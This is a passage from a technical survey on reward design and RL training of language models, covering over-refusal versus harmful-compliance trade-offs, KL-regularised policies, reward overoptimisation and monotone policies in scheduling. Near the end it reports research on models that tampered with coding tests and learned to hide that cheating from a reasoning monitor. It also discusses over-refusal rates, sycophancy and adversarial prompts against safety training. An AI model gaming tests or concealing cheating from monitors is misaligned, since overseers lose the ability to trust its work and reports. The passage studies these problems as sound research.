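| Gemma-2-9B | 50% → 40% | 0% → 0% | 68% → 60% | 3% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% → 20% | 0% → 0% | 65% → 54% | 3% → 3% |

With bare refusals, the models already answered almost no harmful prompts after 256 examples, and more examples mainly made them refuse safe prompts. With reasons only, Llama stopped answering harmful prompts while still answering about 70% of safe ones. This shows that a model can reduce violations without refusing much more. But the other three models answered fewer safe prompts and improved little or not at all on harmful ones.

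The reasons-only format also did well against adversarial prompts designed to get around safety training. With 256 safety examples, three of the four models answered fewer of these prompts on average than when they were trained on bare refusals, and the fourth answered about as many. All four answered many more safe prompts. However, they also answered 3 to 5 percentage points more of the direct harmful requests in the table.

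These figures depend partly on the scoring. An automated judge counted an answer to a safe prompt as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it also gave the requested information. This makes over-refusal look more common than it would under a narrower definition, but the judge applied the same rule to both formats.

Kim and Kim argue that bare refusals teach models to react to superficial cues. In one test, they attached refusal statements to training examples involving a particular keyword. When the keyword was "steal", the share of safe questions containing it that Mistral answered fell from 68% to 40%.

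Lu and colleagues instead add a training stage before refusal training, which teaches the model to represent harmful prompts differently from harmless prompts that resemble them. They report that this reduces over-refusal while preserving safety. One of their five over-refusal tests uses the same prompt collection as the added stage, so the other four are better evidence that the method generalises.

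Comparisons between models also show that more refusal does not necessarily mean fewer violations. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful responses to toxic ones (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, the results for four of the models were:

| model | harmless prompts refused | harmful responses to toxic prompts |
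|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did better than Llama on both measures, and Airavata did badly on both. This is compatible with the trade-off Lu and colleagues found during training. Stronger safety training can increase both kinds of refusal within one model, while a different model that better distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts makes fewer errors of both kinds. The rates of harmful responses are less certain than the refusal rates because the audit's two automated judges often disagreed about which responses were harmful.

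## Policies held near a reference policy

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference policy. The reference policy already writes fluent text and has many abilities that the reward doesn't measure, and the penalty helps preserve them. With this penalty, the best policy usually spreads its probability over many actions, so a prediction about which direction the policy moves has to cover a whole distribution instead of a single optimal action.

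### The best policy for one decision

Let π₀(a) be the reference's probability of action a, and π(a) the new policy's. The charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)],

which is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The KL-regularised policy maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π, π₀).

The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1:

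π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. The formula implies that r(a) = β log[π*(a)/π₀(a)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. π* is called an exponential tilt of the reference policy.

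The tilt gives positive probability to exactly the actions that have positive probability under the reference. As β falls towards zero, the tilt approaches an optimum of the reward alone. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses this limit for bounded rewards. Actions that tie for the highest reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference.

We can treat a language model's complete response as one action. The formula then describes the exact optimum, but nobody can sample from it directly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that computing the next token's probability would require summing over every possible continuation. Developers approximate the tilt by training, or by generating several responses and selecting among them.

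### Increasing differences move the whole distribution

Suppose the reward depends on a parameter θ, and compare the best policies at θ and at a higher value θ′. The reference probabilities cancel from their ratio:

π_θ′(a)/π_θ(a) = constant × exp([r(a, θ′) − r(a, θ)]/β).

Under increasing differences, r(a, θ′) − r(a, θ) never falls as a rises, so the ratio of the new policy's probability of a to the old policy's never falls either. The new policy is therefore higher than the old one in the likelihood-ratio order. This order is stronger than first-order stochastic dominance, so the average of any function that increases with the action rises or stays the same.

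Take actions 0, 1 and 2 with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a reward of θa, and β = 1.

| θ | probability of 0 | probability of 1 | probability of 2 | mean action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 |

The probability of action 1 rises and then falls, because the theorem does not fix the direction for a single action between the extremes.

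Increasing differences is both sufficient and necessary for the result to hold for every reference policy. If the gain from some higher action over a lower one shrinks, the policy's mean falls under a reference that allows only those two actions. Single crossing is not enough, because the KL penalty makes the policy depend on the size of each gain as well as its sign. In an earlier example, the gain from the higher of two actions fell from 5 to 1, and the unregularised agent chose the higher action both times. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the KL-regularised policy's probability of choosing that action falls from 99.3% to 73.1%.

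Language model responses have no natural order, but we can rank them by a feature such as length. If the designer adds θ to the reward for each unit of the feature, raising θ shifts the feature's whole distribution up, whatever else the reward contains.

### Many steps

In an MDP, the designer can apply the charge in each state the agent visits and discount it along with the reward, as in the objective that *The Policy Cliff* describes. The best policy in state s is still a tilt, with Q in place of the reward:

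π*(a | s) is proportional to π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β),

and the value of the state is a smoothed maximum,

V(s) = β log Σ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).

The policy in a state moves up with θ if Q has increasing differences in the action and θ. As in an ordinary MDP, increasing differences in the reward alone do not ensure this.

Light's assumptions are enough if the available actions and the reference policy are the same in every state. Q then has increasing differences in each pair of the state, the action and θ. The smoothed maximum preserves increasing differences in the state and θ, as the ordinary maximum does, so his induction still works. If the reference policy varies with the state, it must satisfy a further condition, because a reference that favours bad actions in high states could make those states worth less than low ones.

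The occupancy inequality needs no new assumptions. Each policy's total KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so the penalties cancel when we add the two optimality inequalities. Rewarding a feature more therefore still cannot reduce its expected discounted total.

The act-or-wait example shows both results. With an even reference in every state and β = 1, the best policy behaves as follows.

| bonus b for each use of "act" | choice in s without the charge | probability of acting in s with it | discounted uses of "act" with it |
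|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | wait | 55% | 0.55 |
| 0 | act | 99% | 1.00 |
| 5 | act | 93% | 1.05 |
| 10 | wait | 29% | 1.51 |

The charge makes the response gradual, but the probability of acting in s still rises and then falls.

### Changing the charge instead of the reward

Lowering β also moves the policy, but not always towards higher actions. Let h = 1/β, so a higher h means stronger optimisation. Increasing θ adds to the gains from higher actions, while increasing h multiplies all gains by the same factor. If higher actions earn less, increasing h makes the agent choose them less often. So lowering β moves the policy towards actions with higher rewards, which need not be the actions the designer ranks highest.

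Differentiating the tilt gives the rate of change. The logarithm of an action's probability changes at the rate r(a) − E[r], where E is the average under the current policy. For any quantity f,

dE[f]/dh = Cov(f, r).

When f is the reward, this is the variance of the reward, which is never negative. The expected reward therefore rises with h until the policy takes only actions with the same reward. The divergence also rises, at a rate of h times the variance. For small h, the divergence is about ½h² times the variance under the reference policy. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same approximation.

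*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that each tilt earns the highest reward possible at its level of divergence. A designer can therefore set a limit K on the divergence and find the β that meets it, as with the multiplier in a constrained MDP. Here the divergence changes smoothly with β, so there are no gaps to fill by mixing policies.

### When the true objective turns back

The reward in training is usually a proxy for what the designer wants. When the covariance formula is applied to the true objective, the covariance can be positive or negative. Suppose three actions have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2, and true values 0, 1 and −3.

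| h | divergence | expected proxy reward | expected true value | covariance of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.28 | −0.34 | −0.88 |

At first, stronger optimisation mostly moves probability from action 0 to action 1, which improves both measures. Later it mostly moves probability to action 2. The true value peaks when h is about 1.06, where the covariance reaches zero, and then falls. Every row is the exact optimum for the proxy, so better training would not prevent this fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

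Whether it can occur depends on how the true value varies with the proxy score. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves that a tilt based only on scores does not change the relative probabilities of responses with the same score. We can therefore replace each response's true value with the reference policy's average true value at that score. If this average never falls as the score rises, the likelihood-ratio order implies that the expected true value never falls as h rises. The example violates this condition because the average falls from 1 to −3 at the top score.

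*Steered Not Stirred* also shows that the full gain in true value equals the covariance, under the reference, between the true value and the ratio of new to old probabilities. In principle, a designer could use this to predict the effect of a lower β from the reference's responses, without training. But at h = 3 the ratio for action 2 is 32, and the action appears only once in 100 responses on average, so the estimate would depend heavily on a few rare cases.

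The expected true value has at most one turning point if the average true value at each score has a single peak or a single trough. Khalaf and colleagues claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. If we add a fourth action to the example, with a reference probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 3 and a true value of 10, the expected true value still peaks at about 0.48, but then drops to −2.0 at h = 5 and rises to 5.9 at h = 10.

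The same formula applies to qualities the designer does not want to increase, such as a language model's tendency to agree with its user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a form of training that prevents agreement from rising. Among the policies that meet this requirement, its solution is the one closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would produce.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

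Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the best-known early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained proxy models on its preferences. As the optimised policy moved away from the reference, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence and then fell.

The tilt formulas explain the early part of this curve. For small h, true value rises by about h times its covariance with the proxy, while the divergence grows as h². The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

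Khalaf and colleagues ran similar tests with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. In one test they made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen temperature earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small proxy models on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. With some of these proxies, the true reward rose and then fell. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best to leave the reference unchanged. Finding the right setting requires some true scores for calibration.

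Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and an expected divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

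σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K again follows the square-root law. The limit from M arises because the comparisons provide no information about responses they leave out. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one. The expected maximum of n normal variables grows only like √(2 log n). Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow with the logarithm of M. Doubling the data would then justify only about 0.69 more units of divergence.

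They tested the prediction about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, which raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. However, log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, the advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

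Their theory explains why gains level off but not why they fall. The proxy in their proof is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so the policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward and cannot fall as K rises. Real proxies lack this property. The experiments reweighted or selected from fixed pools of 8,192 responses per prompt instead of training a policy. The paper leaves policy training and tests on human preferences to future work.

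### Designing a reward for use with a KL charge

Even a designer who knows the true objective might do better by training on a different reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses to a political question. The reference policy gives the left-leaning response with probability 0.9 and the neutral response with probability 0.1, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With β = 1, training on these values raises the probability of the neutral response only to 0.23, for an expected value of 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises that probability to 0.69, for an expected value of 1.69.

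They then derive the best reward when every reward must lie between 0 and some bound B. It equals B for responses whose true value is above the expected true value of the resulting policy, and 0 for those below it. By the covariance formula, a small increase in one response's reward makes that response more likely and all the others less likely, which improves the average true value exactly when that response is better than average. Because no reward exceeds B, the divergence cannot exceed B/β.

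In the three-action example with θ = 1, suppose that the true value of action a is a and that B is 2. Rewards equal to the true values (0, 1, 2) give a mean true value of 1.35, while the threshold reward (0, 0, 2) gives 1.43. But because the threshold reward is the same for actions 0 and 1, the probability of action 0 rises from 18% to 22%, so the distribution is not higher in the likelihood-ratio order.

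The threshold reward also increases the divergence, from 0.32 to 0.47. Keeping the true values as rewards and lowering β to 0.8 would instead give a mean of 1.49 at almost the same divergence. In general, for a single prompt, tilting by the true value gives the best trade-off between value and divergence. The threshold therefore needs another justification, such as a need to bound the reward or to adapt its strength to each prompt. In tests that steered fixed models as they generated text, Wang and colleagues report that their method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons with each alternative on average, with GPT-4 as the judge.

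### Direction and continuity are separate

A designer may also want small changes in reward to have small effects. *The Policy Cliff* proves that this always holds for Q, since changing every reward by at most δ changes Q by at most δ/(1 − γ). It also holds for the optimal policy if each state has a unique optimal action under the original reward and all nearby rewards.

The guarantee fails at ties. Suppose a state has two optimal actions and the policy takes the first. Raising Q by a tiny ε for the second action alone makes it the unique optimum, so the policy switches. The Bellman equation then gives a reward that produces the new Q and differs from the old reward by at most (1 + γ)ε. Dividing the probability evenly among optimal actions does not prevent the jump, because if m actions tie, the same change moves a share (m − 1)/m of the probability.

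Entropy regularisation removes the jumps. It pays the agent for randomising, at a rate α, and amounts to a KL charge with β = α and a uniform reference. If two rewards differ by at most δ everywhere, the probability of any set of actions in a state changes by at most

δ / [2α(1 − γ)].

The proof extends to any fixed reference policy. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, a reward change of 0.01 can shift at most 5% of the probability. With α = 0.1 the limit is 50%, so light regularisation rules out a sudden jump but still allows a steep response.

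Whether a policy responds smoothly does not determine whether it moves in only one direction. In the original machine example, the optimal effort jumps from 0 to 1 to 2 as the payment rises, but never falls. In the act-or-wait example with the KL charge, the response is smooth but changes direction. Regularisation can even create a reversal, as it did when the gain shrank from 5 to 1 and only the regularised agent responded.

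### The charge as an adjustment cost

Economists study a similar problem in which a firm or consumer must pay to change an earlier decision. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2024), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, ask when such costs leave the direction of the response unchanged. An agent starts at a choice x that was optimal before the parameter rose and pays a cost that depends on how far it moves from x.

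Their main theorem assumes very little about the cost. If the payoff without the cost is quasi-supermodular and satisfies single crossing, an optimum exists, and the cost is "minimally monotone", then some new optimum is at least as high as x. A cost is minimally monotone if cancelling all the downward parts of a move, or all the upward parts, never raises the cost of the move. Fixed and quadratic costs both meet this condition.

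The proof adds one step to the earlier one for actions with several components. Let x′ be optimal after the change. By the earlier argument, the join x ∨ x′ is at least as good as x′ at the new parameter, ignoring the cost. Moving from x to the join keeps the upward parts of the move to x′ and drops the downward ones, so its cost is no higher. The join is therefore optimal too. The standard theorem is not enough here because subtracting the cost can destroy quasi-supermodularity.

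Their version of the Le Chatelier principle states that some short-run choice, made with the cost, lies between the starting point and the long-run choice, made without it. This needs a stronger condition, that moving any component back towards its starting value never raises the cost. Without this condition, the agent can overshoot. Suppose an agent at 0 would now prefer 2, but moves of more than 0 and less than 3 are impossible and all others are free. The agent goes to 3 in the short run.

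The KL charge meets the first condition but not the second. Dekel and colleagues check this for a person who chooses how optimistic to be and pays for departing from a realistic belief. Beliefs, like policies, are probability distributions, and we can order them by first-order stochastic dominance. For three outcomes, take these distributions:

- The reference is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).
- G is (1/4, 0, 3/4).
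- H is (1/8, 1/8, 3/4).

H is higher than G, and G is higher than the reference. Yet H has a smaller divergence from the reference (0.36) than G does (0.54), because G gives the middle outcome zero probability.

This can make the chosen policy overshoot the one that would be best without the penalty. Suppose a designer can deploy only these three policies, and the rewards of the three actions change from (0, −1, −2) to (0, −0.8, 2). The reference was the best policy before the change. After it, G has an expected reward of 1.5 and H has 1.4, so G is best without a penalty. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the values become 0.96 for G and 1.04 for H, so the designer chooses H, which is further from the reference in the order than G is.

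The policy cannot overshoot in a single decision if every distribution is available and the reference gives every action some probability. Such a reference could have been optimal before the change only if all actions had the same reward. Single crossing then implies that the new reward never falls as the action rises, so lowering β moves the policy steadily up from the reference towards the long-run optimum.

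The theorem assumes that the starting policy was optimal for the earlier reward. This limits its use for language models, because their reference policy rarely meets that condition. If the new reward favours low actions, the trained policy will be lower than the reference even if θ has just risen. The likelihood-ratio result avoids this problem because it compares two trained policies with the same reference.

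Dekel and colleagues also let the agent adjust repeatedly, with a penalty each time for the distance from its latest choice. The KL counterpart is to train in rounds, using each round's policy as the reference for the next. If the reward and β stay the same, the exponential factors multiply, so n rounds give the same policy as one round with a penalty weight of β/n. In the overoptimisation example, one round at β = 1 raises the true value from 0.36 to 0.48, but after three rounds it is −0.34.

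## Trained policies that depart from the predicted direction

When a designer changes a reward and the trained policy moves the wrong way, either the optimum itself moved that way, as it does in state s of the act-or-wait problem, or the optimum moved as predicted and training failed to find it. Training failures are easiest to study when we know that the optimal policy is monotone, because any departure from monotonicity is then an error.

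### A small error near a tie

Suppose a machine earns 4 per period when it is new, 2 when it is worn and 1.4 when it is very worn. If the agent keeps the machine, its condition is equally likely to stay the same or get one step worse, except that a very worn machine stays very worn. The agent can instead pay 1.5 to order a new machine, which arrives in the next period. The discount factor is ½. The optimal policy is a threshold policy that keeps a new machine and replaces one that is worn or very worn. The table compares the true values of Q with estimates that an agent might have learned.

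| condition | true Q, keep | true Q, replace | estimated Q, keep | estimated Q, replace | optimal action | trained action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | 6.6 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.9 | keep | keep |
| worn | 3.75 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.85 | replace | replace |
| very worn | 3 | 3.2 | 3.12 | 3.08 | replace | keep |

No estimate is off by more than 0.12, but the agent replaces a worn machine and keeps a very worn one. The true gain from replacing a very worn machine is only 0.2, so two errors of 0.12 in opposite directions are enough to reverse the choice. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the agent can choose the wrong action only where the right one is better by at most 2ε. Each mistake then lowers the value by at most 2ε, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

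The actual loss depends on where the agent starts. If it starts with a very worn machine, it keeps the machine forever and collects 2.8 instead of 3.2. If it starts with a new machine, it loses nothing, because it always replaces the machine before it becomes very worn. The number of states where the policy violates a threshold is therefore a poor guide to the reward lost.

A trained policy can also depart from the predicted direction when a reward parameter changes. The policies trained before and after the change have separate errors, so when two actions have nearly equal value, the trained action can fall even though the optimal action rises.

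### Why the errors are uneven

An agent learns most about the states it visits most. If it starts with a new machine and follows the optimal policy, its machine is new in two thirds of periods in the long run and worn in one third. The machine is never very worn, so the agent can learn about that state only from exploration or from mistakes early in training.

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to represent Q or the policy, can make this problem worse. Training a network to estimate Q usually reduces the average squared error over the collected data. If very worn machines make up 1% of the data, an error of 0.12 there adds only as much to that average as an error of 0.012 in every state. The states also share the network's parameters, so an update that improves the estimate for new machines can worsen the estimate for very worn ones.

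A simpler approximation can rule out some reversals. If the estimated gain from replacing is linear in wear, its sign can change only once, though the threshold might be in the wrong place.

Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates introduces another bias, because the agent tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. The Bellman equation passes this bias back to earlier states. It is usually worst where data are scarce.

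Stopping training early can also leave actions in the wrong order. Some methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in proportion to how often the agent visits a state and how much it gains there. Suppose that 35% of training steps involve a worn machine and 5% a very worn one, and that, for simplicity, the gains from replacing them stay fixed at their true values of 0.05 and 0.2. If the agent starts with even odds of replacing either machine, the log-odds of replacing rise at rates proportional to 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175 for the worn machine and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for the very worn one. The agent therefore becomes more likely at first to replace the worn machine than the very worn one, although with enough training it would replace both.

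### A better action that training never finds

In the act-or-wait problem, the agent should act in state s when the bonus is 5. When the bonus is 10, it should wait in s and act in both later steps, which earns 17.1 instead of the 15 it would get by acting in s. If we raise the bonus from 5 to 10 and continue training from the old policy, that policy has rarely visited the later steps. If it acts there with probability q, waiting is worth 17.1q, so waiting beats acting in s only if q is above about 0.88.

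At q = ½, waiting earns 8.55, so the agent's first attempts at waiting make waiting look much worse than acting. The agent then waits less often, which gives it fewer chances to improve in the later steps. Its total use of "act" may stay at 1 instead of rising to 1.71.

An agent that first learned the optimal policy at a bonus of 12 already acts in both later steps, so it keeps waiting when the bonus falls to 10. The two agents have the same final reward but behave differently because they started from different policies. If a designer tests a series of bonuses and starts each run from the previous policy, the switch may occur at a different bonus when the bonuses are increasing than when they are decreasing.

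This kind of dependence on the starting policy is a training failure. With a KL penalty, however, the optimal policy itself depends on the reference policy, so two perfectly trained agents with different reference policies should behave differently.

Runs can also end differently because training drifts among equally good responses. *The Policy Cliff* points out that each update uses a small random sample of data, which adds noise that can keep the drift going.

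### Checking inputs outside the training data

Testing a policy on typical inputs can miss errors on rare ones. *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023) uses an optimisation solver to search for such errors. The policy it tests allocates up to 30 blocks of radio capacity to one group of users in a mobile network, using a small neural network with 19 inputs and one hidden layer of 32 neurons. The solver compares two copies of the network whose inputs differ in a single feature, and searches for any case where the allocation moves in the wrong direction.

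The policy never reduced the allocation when the group's wireless signal got worse. But the solver found a case in which demand from other groups fell and the policy gave this group less capacity instead of the same amount or more. That case was not in the training data. The solver also found an input where changes of no more than 0.0001, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved the allocation by 16 blocks.

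These violations may not be training failures, because Zangooei and colleagues did not prove that the optimal policy has the properties they expected. Algorithms of this kind aim to meet each group's service requirements with as little capacity as possible, so it is not obvious that a group should receive more when others need less. The jump of 16 blocks could also be optimal if two allocations that far apart are almost equally good.

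The method gives a definite answer for the whole range of inputs, but so far it works only for small networks. Checking a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and 15 possible actions took 0.87 seconds, but checking one with larger layers could take hours.

### Thresholds in transmission scheduling

Transmission scheduling gives a better test, because here researchers have proved some properties of the optimal policy. In the problem that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Structure-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Transmission Scheduling*, study, many sensors share a smaller number of wireless channels. The scheduler wants the receiver's estimates of what the sensors measure to be accurate, and those estimates get worse as a sensor's last delivered reading gets older. They call a policy a threshold policy if it has two properties:

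- If a sensor has a channel, it keeps that channel when the connection between the two improves.
- If a sensor has a channel, it gets the same channel or a better one when its last reading is older.

The first property holds because today's channel quality doesn't affect tomorrow's in this model, so improving one connection makes every schedule that uses it at least as good as before and doesn't change the value of the others. So if the best schedule used that connection before, some schedule that uses it is still best.

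Chen and colleagues compared ordinary deep reinforcement learning with versions that favour threshold policies. Before choosing an action, the modified algorithm checks what the network would do if one sensor's reading were slightly newer. If the sensor would get a channel in that case, the algorithm tries to give it the same channel or a better one now. It also adds a penalty to the training loss when a sampled action violates the threshold structure. The algorithm drops these rules in the last stage of training, so the policy can still depart from that structure if doing so helps.

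The modified algorithms halved the training time and reduced estimation error by 10–25%. The error of the ordinary policies was therefore 11–33% higher than that of the modified ones, and at least that far above the optimum. It is less clear how much of this excess came from threshold violations, because the rules also changed which actions the agent tried during training, and better exploration could have improved the policy in other ways.

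At the time, Chen and colleagues had no proof that the optimal policy was a threshold. They found the exact solution for a case with two sensors and one channel, saw the expected pattern, and applied it to larger problems. *Goal-oriented Transmission Scheduling* (Chen and Liu, 2025) reports that the group later proved the threshold structure, and adds a proof that the optimal policy is monotone in channel quality.

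Chen and Liu also use these properties during training to score whether the network's value estimates and actions respond to the state in the proven way. They include the scores in the training loss and use them to decide which past experience to keep for reuse. Their method improved performance by 25–45% and cut convergence time by about 40%. It handled up to 40 devices and 20 channels, where the scheduler has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible actions. Algorithms that learned only from stored experience failed to converge at that size.

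These gains do not measure the benefit of monotonicity alone, because the new method also combines fresh and stored experience in a way the older algorithms did not.

### Building the order into the algorithm

Algorithms can impose order on the estimated values, on the gains from one action over another, or on the policy. In the machine example, the estimated value should never rise with wear. A simple algorithm can enforce this by correcting the other estimates after each update. If a new observation lowers the estimate for a worn machine below that for a very worn machine, the algorithm lowers the very worn machine's estimate to match. Each observation then provides information about several states, which can speed up learning considerably.

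Ordered values don't guarantee an ordered policy, though. In the table above, both columns of estimates already fall as wear increases, but the trained policy is still wrong. *Semantic-aware Transmission Scheduling* (2023) proves this kind of monotonicity for Q in a scheduling problem and builds it into deep reinforcement learning. Such a constraint can improve the estimates, but it would not have detected the error in the table.

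To correct that error, an algorithm has to make the estimated gains from replacing the machine rise with wear, as the true gains do. The estimates are −0.6, 0.15 and −0.04. The closest non-decreasing sequence, by squared distance, changes the last two to their average, 0.055. The agent then replaces both worn and very worn machines, which is optimal. Djonin and Krishnamurthy's projection of Q estimates for packet transmission uses the same principle.

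One can also restrict the policy directly to be monotone, which with two actions requires only a threshold. Moving the threshold past one state changes the action in that state alone, so the effect on total reward depends only on the gain from switching actions there and how often the agent visits that state. Krishnamurthy's tutorial suggests replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth curve with two parameters, position and steepness. The agent can then adjust both using simulated costs, without knowing the transition probabilities.

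With more actions, the algorithm can penalise violations instead of forbidding them. If μ(x) is the action in state x, Krishnamurthy's paper on interval dominance describes a penalty proportional to

Σ max{0, μ(x) − μ(x + 1)}.

The penalty is zero for a policy that rises with the state, however large its jumps. If we number "keep" as 0 and "replace" as 1, the trained policy in the table has a penalty of 1 because it falls from "replace" to "keep". Krishnamurthy explains that the penalty makes the cost surface steeper in the direction of monotone policies, so the search converges faster.

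He also points out that a monotone policy with A actions changes at no more than A − 1 states. With three actions and 200 states, two switching points are enough to describe it. The tutorial uses this fact in a different penalty, which applies to every change in the action probabilities between neighbouring states. This discourages scattered changes but also penalizes genuine thresholds. If the penalty is too large, it favours a policy that takes the same action everywhere.

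*Online revenue maximization for server pricing* gives a guarantee for an algorithm that estimates Q from sampled data and then computes a pricing policy that is monotone by construction. With high probability, the policy's revenue falls short of any other policy's by no more than a stated bound. The part of the bound from estimating Q shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. Monotonicity also makes the policy incentive compatible here, so customers cannot gain by misreporting what they want. A violation could therefore do harm beyond the immediate loss of revenue.

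### When the assumed order is wrong

If the optimal policy is not monotone, a hard monotonicity constraint prevents the agent from reaching it. In the earlier example with four states and three actions, the optimal action fell from 3 in state 2 to 1 in state 3. If all four states are equally likely, the optimal policy earns 2.75 per period on average. The best monotone policy always takes action 1 and earns 2.5. If an algorithm repaired the apparent violation by raising the action in state 3 to 3, the resulting policy would earn only 2.

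A constrained agent can outperform an unconstrained one even when the assumed order is wrong and the constraint excludes the optimal policy, because it has fewer policies to search. A penalty that shrinks during training, or a final unconstrained stage like the one Chen and colleagues use, is safer than a hard constraint. If the policy departs from the assumed order in the unconstrained stage and consistently earns more reward, the order was probably wrong.

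### Changing rewards for language models

Developers cannot compute the exact optimum for a large language model, but they can sometimes predict which way it will move. *The Policy Cliff* describes an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) on the length of a model's reasoning. Each prompt included a target length. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token by which the reasoning missed the target, so missing it by 1,000 tokens reduced the reward by 0.3.

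Let c(n) be the highest chance of a correct answer with reasoning of length n, and let t be the target. If accuracy does not otherwise depend on the target, the model should choose n to maximise

c(n) − 0.0003 |t − n|.

A higher target never reduces the gain from longer reasoning, so this payoff has increasing differences in n and t. However length affects accuracy, the optimal length cannot fall when the target rises, except when several lengths are tied for optimal. The trained models behaved as predicted and kept close to their targets. They were also more accurate at every token budget than a comparison model whose reasoning had a fixed limit. But this experiment varied the target, not the weight on the length penalty.

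A penalty can also change the feature it measures as predicted without producing the behaviour the designer wants. *The Policy Cliff* discusses work by Baker and colleagues (2025) on models that cheated on coding tasks by tampering with the tests. The researchers penalized a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model then solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty, but it also learned to cheat without revealing this in its reasoning, and the monitor almost never caught the cheating that remained.

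The occupancy inequality predicts only that flagged reasoning will not increase at the optimum. Cheating that the monitor misses carries no penalty, so it can continue or even increase. *The Policy Cliff* interprets the result as a sudden jump from open to hidden cheating. But comparing one penalty with no penalty cannot show whether the change is sudden or gradual. Testing this would require training models with several penalty sizes in between.

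*The Policy Cliff* also reports two perturbation experiments on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles text and images. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each class. One training run used the original setup, a second used a slightly modified safety reward model, and a third kept the original reward models but omitted about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Each change greatly altered results on safety and human-values tests that differed from the training data.

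Xu concludes that small changes in the reward can cause large changes in the policy. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only one model per condition. Xu also notes that repeated training runs often differ because of noise, so some of the differences might have appeared without any change in the reward. However, Xu reports that two software frameworks gave similar training curves and final performance, so noise is less likely to explain the whole effect.

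The experiments also do not directly test the theorem about jumps. The theorem concerns the optimal policy and a measured change in reward, but Xu does not say how much the new safety model changed the rewards for individual responses. The results also do not show whether behaviour moved in the wrong direction, because neither change had a predicted direction.

### Incentives in prompts

A designer may also try to influence a trained model by describing an incentive in its prompt. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) argues that something counts as an incentive only if the designer can set it, the agent can observe it, it depends on verified results, and it changes what the agent can do or what it receives. A motivational message in a prompt does not meet these conditions.

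Su tested this in 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks with verifiable results. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources available to the agent raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100% (p = 0.008), at 4.8 times the cost.

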